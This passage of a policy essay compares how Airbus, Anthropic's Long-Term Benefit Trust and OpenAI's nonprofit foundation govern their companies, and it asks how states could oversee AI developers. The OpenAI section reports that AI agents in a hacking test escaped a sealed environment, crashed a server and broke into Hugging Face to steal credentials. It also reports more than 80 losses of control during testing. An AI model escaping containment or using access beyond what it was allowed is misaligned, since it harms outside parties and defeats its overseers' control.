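### The settlement of 2012 and 2013

The main shareholders agreed on a new structure in December 2012, weeks after the merger failed. They reused many of the mechanisms that negotiators had drawn up for the merger, according to City AM's *Shareholders clinch deal on EADS structure*. EADS (2012) announced that a much more limited agreement among the three governments would replace the old shareholder agreement. France and Germany would each hold about 12 percent and Spain about 4 percent. France already owned 15 percent, so it agreed to place the extra 3 percent in a Dutch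 foundation without voting rights, as DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012) reports.

Shareholders approved all the changes on 27 March 2013, and the new structure took effect in early April. EADS's *Documentation for the Extraordinary General Meeting* (2013) lists 15 resolutions, covering new articles of association, a share buyback and 12 directors, and makes each conditional on all the others. No government could therefore approve some and reject others.

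| | In 2000 | Since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Top posts | Two chairmen, two chief executives | One of each |
| Board | 11 directors, seven votes for any decision | 12 directors, no veto for any group of them |
| Who proposes directors | The main shareholders | A committee of the board |
| French state's veto | Large deals, alliances and missiles | Missiles |
| Limit on outside investors | Must bid for the whole company at one third | May not hold more than 15% |

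Private investors acting together are subject to the same 15 percent limit as a single investor, but the three governments hold 26 percent between them and have agreed on how to vote on some matters.

Separate agreements protect the sensitive military work, which Airbus keeps in national subsidiaries. Airbus' *Registration Document 2020* (2021) gives the terms:

- France can veto a transfer of shares in the ballistic missile business. It can also buy those shares in some circumstances, such as when an outside investor acquires more than 15 percent of Airbus.
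- Germany can buy sensitive activities if Airbus wants to sell them to an outsider, move them out of Germany or give them up.
- Spain, which had no such agreement until February 2021, can buy sensitive assets that Airbus plans to sell outside the group or the country.

France and Germany can each approve or reject three outside directors of their own national subsidiary, but cannot propose or appoint them. Two of each country's three must also sit on Airbus's main board, so four of the 12 seats there go to people whom Paris or Berlin has accepted. The company chooses the candidates, but a government that keeps rejecting them might eventually get one it prefers. If one of the security agreements ends, the state concerned can propose two directors, and the other governments must try to get them elected.

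The three states also protect this structure by agreeing to vote against any change to Airbus's articles unless France and Germany both support it. If a change needs two thirds of the votes cast, their combined 26 percent can block it when turnout is below 78 percent. The governments can therefore rely on low turnout and their agreement to vote together, without a special threshold like Volkswagen's 80 percent rule, which Lower Saxony needs to block changes with its 20 percent.

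At the end of 2025, France and Germany each held 11 percent of Airbus and Spain held 4 percent, according to Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026). The notice classifies all 12 directors as independent except the chief executive, Guillaume Faury.

An informal balance outlasted the written one. For most of the time since 2007, one of the chairman and chief executive has been French and the other German. In April 2026 Airbus announced that Amparo Moraleda, who is Spanish, would succeed René Obermann, who is German, as chair in October.

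### Whether the reform made Airbus successful

Airbus delivered 793 commercial aircraft in 2025 and had revenue of €73.4 billion, compared with €49.1 billion for EADS in 2011. Enders predicted in 2012 that the board and managers would decide strategy without interference from particular shareholders after the reform, but the company's later growth does not by itself show that the reform caused it.

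Much of the growth has other explanations, though. EADS had launched the A350 in 2006 and its best-selling A320neo in 2010, both under the old shareholder agreement. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and US regulators limited its production after a panel blew off in flight in January 2024. Airlines also wanted more aircraft than the two companies could build. Airbus (2026) reports that Faury, commenting on the 2025 results, attributed the planned increase in production to global demand and said engine shortages were a serious problem, neither of which has much to do with how governments vote their shares.

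The reform deserves more credit for removing a source of delay. Since 2013, no quarrel between the two sides has left the company without a chief executive, as one did in 2005. In 2019, Enders also announced the end of A380 production, although the aircraft had long been a symbol of European cooperation and the decision put jobs at risk in several countries. The decision would probably have been much harder when either side could block it, but weak sales might have forced it anyway.

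Ending joint management did not stop misconduct at Airbus. In 2020 the company agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States into conduct that had begun under the old structure.

### How governments still influence Airbus

The governments that own a quarter of Airbus are also important customers. Under a June 2025 agreement, OCCAR, the agency that manages joint European arms purchases, would take seven A400M military transport aircraft for France and Spain earlier than planned (Airbus, 2025). When Airbus reported the agreement, it was still discussing the aircraft's future with the countries that first ordered it. Government orders can keep a production line open, but legislators can see them in a defence budget, so they are easier to scrutinise than a private call to a chief executive.

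Governments have also lent Airbus money to develop airliners, and Airbus repays the loans as it sells the planes. The World Trade Organization found that some of these loans were illegal subsidies, and in 2019 it authorised US tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. Airbus is planning a successor to the A320 for the late 2030s. If it asks for new loans, each government will be able to bargain over where the work goes.

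Governments have even more influence over the joint fighter project of France, Germany and Spain, because they decide whether to pay for it. Airbus represents Germany in the project, and Dassault Aviation represents France. In 2025 the two companies quarrelled publicly over who should lead work on the aircraft, and ministers tried to mediate. Airbus also owns about a tenth of Dassault, but it has promised to consult the French state before voting at Dassault's shareholder meetings, so France can influence how Airbus votes.

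Joint control may return in part of Airbus's business. In October 2025 Airbus signed a memorandum with Leonardo of Italy and Thales of France to combine their space activities. The Italian state is the largest shareholder in Leonardo, and the French state is the largest in Thales. Airbus would own 35 percent of the new company and the others 32.5 percent each, and the three plan to control it jointly. If they disagree about which country's factories should build satellites, they could face the same problem EADS had with the A350.

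### Narrow vetoes for an AI developer

The Airbus settlement suggests that governments should list the assets they need to protect and keep vetoes over those, while leaving the rest of the business to its managers. An AI developer could put its classified military models in a subsidiary. The state could then block its sale, reject unsuitable directors and step in if a foreign investor bought too much of the parent. The state would have no say in chatbot prices or the choice of chief executive, so a political dispute would be less likely to stop ordinary work.

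Separating sensitive assets is harder in AI than in aerospace. A missile business has its own factories, while a military model may be an adapted version of the model the developer sells to all its customers. If the list names only the military version, the developer could send the original abroad, but if it names the original, the veto covers nearly the whole company. Governments could instead list abilities, such as finding ways into secure computer networks, and extend the veto to any model that shows them in independent tests.

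The rights at Airbus mostly take effect when somebody sells shares or moves an activity, but an AI developer can copy a model's weights to a foreign data centre without selling anything. An AI version of the list would have to require consent for copying the weights, giving outsiders unrestricted access and removing security controls.

Vetoes over transfers would do little to stop a dangerous training run inside the company. The veto list could also include training runs above a set size, or the use of AI to redesign its own successors without human review. Each addition would bring back some of the risk of deadlock that EADS escaped in 2013, so each would need its own deadline and default outcome.

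## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the seven members of the company's board. The trust has five seats, held by trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees cannot veto particular decisions, unlike the French government, which can veto a sale of Airbus's missile business. They can affect a training run or a model release only by advising the company and by choosing the directors who supervise its managers.

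No government takes part in this arrangement, but a state could copy it by letting trustees vote its shares.

### A stockholder with no claim on profits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this legal form with Twitter's. He says Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because they had a duty to shareholders and the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

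The form allows directors to put the public first, but gives them little incentive to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The company therefore created a new kind of stockholder, the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's Class T shares let it elect and remove a majority of the board, but give it no right to profits and no vote on general shareholder matters.

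*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the trust as a "purpose trust". Most trusts manage property for particular people, but a purpose trust exists to pursue an aim, and this trust's aim is the same as Anthropic's.

The trust gained its power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company argued that young firms work best with few people to consult, and that a slow start would let it correct mistakes in an untested design.

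### What trustees must be told

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year so that trustees frequently reassess one another. But if they decide by simple majority, short terms also let any three trustees take control of the trust within a year by refusing to re-elect the other two.

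Trustees can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues add that the company may refuse, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also notify the trust before taking certain actions. Based on a reading of the September 2026 charter, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

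If the trustees objected to such a transfer, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them before it went ahead. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly, through the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the securities filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

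Even the directors' role in releasing a model is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If managers can approve a release themselves, the trust's main remedy is to elect directors who will overrule or dismiss them.

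### Founders and employees after the stock-market listing

Anthropic (2026) completed its stock-market listing on 20 November. In September it had asked shareholders to give its seven founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under the new structure, a company that the founders run holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce that percentage.

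| Board seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Holders of common shares | The founders' company |
| One | Investors with preferred shares | The founders' company |
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| One "designated" seat | The trust | The trust, unless a board committee objects and employees side with the committee |

Four of the seven founders can normally decide how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders are hardly independent of one another, since they have worked together for years and two of them, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are siblings.

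The designated seat could decide who controls the board. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, when the trust fills the seat or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. If the trust wanted a new chief executive and the designated director disagreed, that director and the founders' three directors would form a majority of four, and the trust could dismiss the director only if the committee or the employees agreed. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

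Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, also sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee. Her seat allows her to help contest the trust's choices.

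Giving employees a key has some merit, because they know the models better than any trustee does and could stop a captured trust from installing a bad director. But managers decide employees' pay and promotion, and a costly safety decision could lower the value of any shares employees own. Many employees would therefore have reasons to back management in a dispute with the trust.

KSL reports that the directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone. The trust would then hold the most power in the company.

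### The 85 percent rule

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree;
- the trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trust can elect a majority of the board;
- a large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

The time limit on agreements with the directors makes sense because trustees who elect most of the board would otherwise be making deals with their own appointees. Anthropic calls the stockholders' route a "failsafe" and designed its threshold to rise as the trust gained power. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the highest threshold in an older charter was 85 percent of the voting power. That threshold applied from one year after the trust's power reached its final stage, which the wiki dates to November 2024.

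Under that rule, stockholders with more than 15 percent of the votes could block the trust's abolition. Non-voting shares did not count, so abolishing the trust could take less than 85 percent of all shares. If business partners held 25 of a company's 100 shares without votes, for example, the owners of 64 of the other 75 could abolish the trust. Anthropic's partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which generally gain votes when sold to an unrelated buyer. Even with full voting rights, Amazon could not have blocked abolition alone if its stake had been subject to the 12 percent cap reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

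By September 2026 the charter no longer let stockholders override the trust. According to loops, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. But loops presumed that the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published, still let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure has required substantial agreement among several parties since the listing.

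The founders' new share would let them block any decision that requires 85 percent of all votes, because the other stockholders would have at most 49.9 percent. To pass such a decision, the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the remaining votes. If a quarter of those votes went uncast, they would need 93 percent of the rest. The founders already control some of these votes, since they also own ordinary shares and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

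Anthropic defends the failsafe by arguing that few people get an experiment like this right the first time. Trustees could misjudge their task or fall under someone's influence, and without an override nobody could correct them. The company's lawyers add that the failsafe protects investors. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replies that stockholders can apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has never shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike.

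An 85 percent threshold is a better safeguard than the essay's title suggests, because investors rarely agree so widely. They are most likely to do so when a decision would cost them all a great deal of money, though, and the trust exists partly to make such decisions possible. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. The founders' votes now greatly reduce the threat of a revolt by outside investors, but they also make the trust more dependent on the founders.

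Investors can also apply pressure without voting. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A long pause in releases might therefore cost the company funding it was counting on, regardless of who elected its directors.

### Four directors and a changing group of trustees

The trust is publicly known to have used its formal powers only to make appointments. By loops's count, it has elected four directors: Jay Kreps, a technology executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but the only seat available for him was one that the trust fills.

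The trust was slow to use its power to elect a majority of the board. If the wiki's date is right, it had that power from November 2024, but its appointees did not hold a majority until Narasimhan joined in April 2026. Kreps resigned the next month, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that split the two groups. The trust had still not filled the seat in late October.

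The trustees have changed even more than the directors. Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. These departures left three trustees, so two could have formed a majority.

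Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four in office in October 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation and is the only original trustee left;
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist.

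None of the trustees made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants on the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. That may still be useful, since judging whether managers are honest takes different skills from judging a model. But the trustees will need technical advice from people who don't report to those managers.

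The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for a company has a reason to avoid offending its managers, even without owning any of its shares. The Sanders bill would make its commissioners wait five years before taking such a job.

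There is no public sign that the trust has ever removed a director. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has threatened to, whether its advice has changed a release, or how individual trustees voted. The trustees may have had real influence in private, since Anthropic's safety policy in 2024 required the company to consult the trust about changes to the policy and to share with it the reasons for releasing a powerful model. Anthropic (2026) included a closing commentary from the trust in its annual Public Benefit Report, but a commentary in the company's own report is a poor substitute for a record of what the trustees advised and how the company responded.

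### Turning the trust into a public one

A government could put a share like Class T into a trust and keep its other shares in the treasury. The trustees would choose directors, and the public would still receive dividends. This would weaken the link between the state's income and its control of the company. However, the law would need to give the trust a narrower purpose than the long-term benefit of humanity, which can justify almost any choice of director. It could require the trustees to elect people who will insist on outside safety tests and refuse to let any party use the models for political gain.

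Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. In a state version of the trust, if a minister picked all five trustees, anyone who controlled that minister could control the trust. A parliament could instead let the government name two, the opposition two and the highest court one. The United States would have less freedom, because under *Buckley* the president would probably have to nominate all five.

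One-year terms would be dangerous in a public trust if politicians controlled reappointment, since a government could replace every trustee within a year. Even with staggered five-year terms, a government that lasted four years could fill four of the five seats. With ten-year terms and one seat opening every two years, the same government could fill only two, unless trustees died or resigned early. Trustees should be removable before their terms end only if a court finds serious misconduct, though a US president might be able to dismiss them anyway after *Slaughter*.

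Letting trustees choose their own successors would keep politicians out, but elections could then never change who controlled a state-owned company. People tend to pick colleagues who think as they do, and three captured trustees could make their control permanent. Anthropic's trustees at least face founders and investors who can oppose them. A better rule for a state-owned company would let the trustees propose a successor and require two thirds of the legislature to approve. If no one was approved by a set deadline, a court could draw a name by lot from two lists, one from the government and one from the opposition. Neither side could then count on gaining from a stalemate, the way the governing coalition gained when RAI's presidency stayed vacant.

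The duty to notify trustees in advance would carry over easily, but it should cover requests from officials as well as decisions by managers, and it should give trustees time to act. If they need 20 days to replace a director but learn of a transfer of model weights only 10 days ahead, the transfer could happen before the new director can vote. The law could suspend the transfer until that vote.

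Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. If a state-owned developer copied this arrangement, the government could be the main body able to sue trustees who were meant to be independent of it, and perhaps nobody would sue trustees who did the government favours. A minority of legislators should therefore also be able to sue.

The effect of the amendment rule would depend heavily on how much of the company the state owned. The assumptions in the table are that 85 percent of all votes can abolish the trust and that the government casts the state's votes on this question.

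| State's share of the votes | Could the government abolish the trust alone? | Could private owners abolish it without the government? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | Yes, with 85 of their 95 points |
| 20% | No | No |
| 50% | No, it would need 70% of the private votes | No |
| 90% | Yes | No |

If the public held a 5 percent stake like the one OpenAI discussed, the trust representing it would last only as long as private investors allowed. If the state owned almost all of the company, the failsafe would let the government dissolve the trust meant to restrain it. The charter could also require consent from the trustees or the opposition, but a legislature could override the charter by passing an ordinary law. A waiting period that ran past the next election would give voters a chance to object first, although the legislature could repeal that too unless the constitution protected it.

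## OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the state attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, whereas the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials, supervise the foundation because it is a charity. In November 2023, when the nonprofit had even more power over the business, its board dismissed the chief executive and reinstated him within five days.

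### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board had full legal control of the subsidiary, and investors had no votes or seats on it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest. By the night of 21 November, the board had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were due to leave.

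Employees put the most pressure on the board. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Many also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Microsoft, the main investor, had committed about $13 billion. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them, and its licence to OpenAI's technology would have helped them continue their work there. Microsoft also supplied the cloud computing OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Some investors reportedly hoped Microsoft would withhold computing credits, though there is no public evidence that it threatened to. Other investors considered suing the board.

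The directors could legally have stood by their decision, but most of the staff would then have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could have restrained them. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a reason to give in. A fuller explanation might have kept some employees on the board's side, but it is hard to know how many.

### What changed in October 2025

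In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the business from the nonprofit, which would have kept some shares and run charitable projects. The plan could hardly go ahead if the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises charities that hold assets there. Delay could also cost OpenAI part of a large investment from SoftBank, which depended on a restructuring by the end of 2025.

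OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

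Special Class N shares give the foundation the right to appoint the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. The foundation can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group of former staff and advocates who opposed the restructuring, explains that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can do so too. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the vote counts all shares and the foundation opposes a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares must support it, so Microsoft could also block it. The foundation would choose the replacement for any director removed.

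Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which weakens one source of pressure from 2023, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft's earlier licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, so the nonprofit could have kept such a system off the market, but Not For Private Gain notes that this exclusion has gone.

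The two attorneys general obtained about 20 commitments in return for not objecting. The most important is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. The foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all of the company's board meetings but may not be a board member.

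### Who must consent, and who only gets notice

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of these rights. The table combines it with the shareholders' removal power.

| Decision | Who can approve or block it | What California's attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a company director | The foundation's board | No notice |
| Removing a company director | The foundation's board, or two thirds of shareholders within the yearly limit | No notice |
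| Releasing a model | The foundation's safety committee can stop it | No notice |
| Selling the company or its major assets | The foundation | 21 days' notice if control of the company changes |
| Changing the company's mission | The foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Weakening the Class N shares | The foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | The foundation | 21 days' notice |
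| Changing the safety committee's authority | The foundation | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| Ending the agreement with California | The foundation and the attorney general | A veto |

The 21-day notice is stronger than it looks. The period does not begin until the attorney general has all the material facts, and the foundation must pay for any experts the office hires to review them. If the attorney general thinks a sale would betray the charity's purpose, 21 days is long enough to ask a court to stop it. Few buyers would want to complete a deal under those conditions. The notice is still weaker than a veto, because a judge would have to agree to stop the sale.

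It is less clear whether the company needs the safety committee's approval to release a model or the committee can only halt releases. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and a separate provision confirms that it can halt releases. The distinction determines whether a release can go ahead when the committee takes no action. The answer should be in a contract between the foundation and the company, but OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

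### The Hugging Face attack and the training pauses

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. A federal judge had refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring in advance. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony from May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had delayed others by asking for more data. Kolter recalled no pushback from the company. The testimony shows that the committee has some influence, but without dates or reasons for the delays, it is hard to tell whether they hurt the company.

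The committee's role in OpenAI's worst known safety failure is even less clear. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in what should have been a sealed environment. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. About 700 agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and stole some of its credentials. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

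A power to stop releases could not have prevented this, because the models did the damage before anyone proposed releasing them. The committee's approval right might also cover testing and training, since the memorandum mentions "model development and deployment". But someone has to tell the committee about a problem before it can act, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes.

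OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. It had provisionally concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. A longer stop followed after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's account in November, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

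OpenAI announced these pauses as company decisions, and it is unclear whether the foundation's committee ordered them, approved them or only heard about them. The difference matters most for restarting, because managers can resume a run they stopped on their own authority, but would presumably have needed the committee's agreement if it had ordered the stop.

### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter served only on the foundation's board, and the attorneys general required a second director to do the same within a year.

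In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives as directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both joined the foundation's board and the company's board, and their banks are OpenAI customers. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September. He has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). His appointment would satisfy the attorneys general's condition if he stays off the company's board, but the reports do not make clear whether he will.

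If nobody else has left, the foundation has 11 directors, at least nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Replacing the company's board would take six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano both voted for it, four more directors would have to vote to replace a board they sit on. Because the two boards have nearly the same members, an outsider who wins over one board would need to persuade few, if any, additional people to win over the other.

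OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards know more about the business than outsiders would, but Kolter, as an observer, gets the same information. The foundation could therefore stay informed without sharing its directors.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim is a little too strong, since the board tried to do so in November 2023, though it failed, and Kolter has since described two formal delays. But neither example shows the present board overruling Altman on something he badly wanted.

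The foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delays. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a safety decision that reduced OpenAI's value by 5 percent would cost the foundation about $10 billion. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, hold no shares in the company.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The foundation could fix much of this problem itself, because it can demand staff and research access from the company without charge, and its own board decides if the two disagree about what the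 foundation needs.

A stock-market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would dilute the foundation's stake but would not by itself end its right to choose directors. If new investors bought 10 percent of the enlarged company, the foundation's stake would fall from 26 percent to 23.4 percent, and dismissing a director would take the votes of 87 percent of the other shares instead of 90 percent. The change would be larger if the 5 percent that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government came from the foundation's shares. Investors might also put pressure on the committee whenever it considered a delay, because they could lose money the next day.

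### California sues the foundation

In late September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the foundation and the company on 16 November. Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices.

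California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to give the attorney general "timely information about its operations" at regular meetings. If the allegation about the testing incidents is true, the state did not get the information it most needed from those meetings.

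The lawsuit is evidence that public officials can act against OpenAI without the foundation's consent. But the complaint's cover page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which the state could also use against a developer with no nonprofit. Bonta did not need the 2025 conditions to sue, and they did not prevent the attack. His special powers over charities matter more if the foundation's directors neglect their duty, for instance by keeping company directors who put profit before safety.

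The attorneys general had their greatest influence before October 2025, while OpenAI was seeking their agreement to its restructuring. Only OpenAI was under time pressure, so it accepted terms that were not in its first plan. The attorneys general would have similar leverage over a sale of the company. But training runs continue unless a court stops them, so an attorney general who objected to one would have to persuade a judge, often after the harm had happened. The attorneys general therefore have something close to a veto over mergers and changes of mission, but a single group of people controls tests and releases.

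In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of more than 50 organisations urged Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from Musk's trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). He cannot end the agreement alone, but his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all the material facts. Evidence that it had hidden something important could give him a way to reopen the matter.

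Companies lobby these officials too. In April, weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for improper and anti-competitive behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Rivals can benefit from an attorney general's power to hurt a developer, and the developer may try to get the same official to act against them.

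### An enforcer with different voters

A president who controlled a publicly held developer could probably dismiss the members of a federal commission that supervised it, but not California's attorney general. Anyone trying to avoid scrutiny would have to win over officials elected by different voters and often from different parties. California's and Delaware's attorneys general are Democrats, while Florida's is a Republican who sued OpenAI, its foundation and Altman in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

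Having more than one enforcer makes neglect less likely and needless lawsuits more likely. If two officials can each sue alone and each errs 20 percent of the time, the rate used for the FEC's two parties, both would ignore serious misconduct only 4 percent of the time, but at least one would bring a bad lawsuit 36 percent of the time. Bad lawsuits are easier to accept than mistaken vetoes at the same rate, because a judge can dismiss a weak case while the company keeps working.

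Officials elsewhere also have local interests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Asianet Newsable, Altman assured Bonta before the 2025 settlement that OpenAI would stay and grow in California, and this helped win approval. The promise is the first item in the memorandum. Jobs in San Francisco have little to do with whether a model is safe, and a state that wants to keep a large employer may hesitate to punish it. A law could forbid enforcers from trading safety conditions for local investment.

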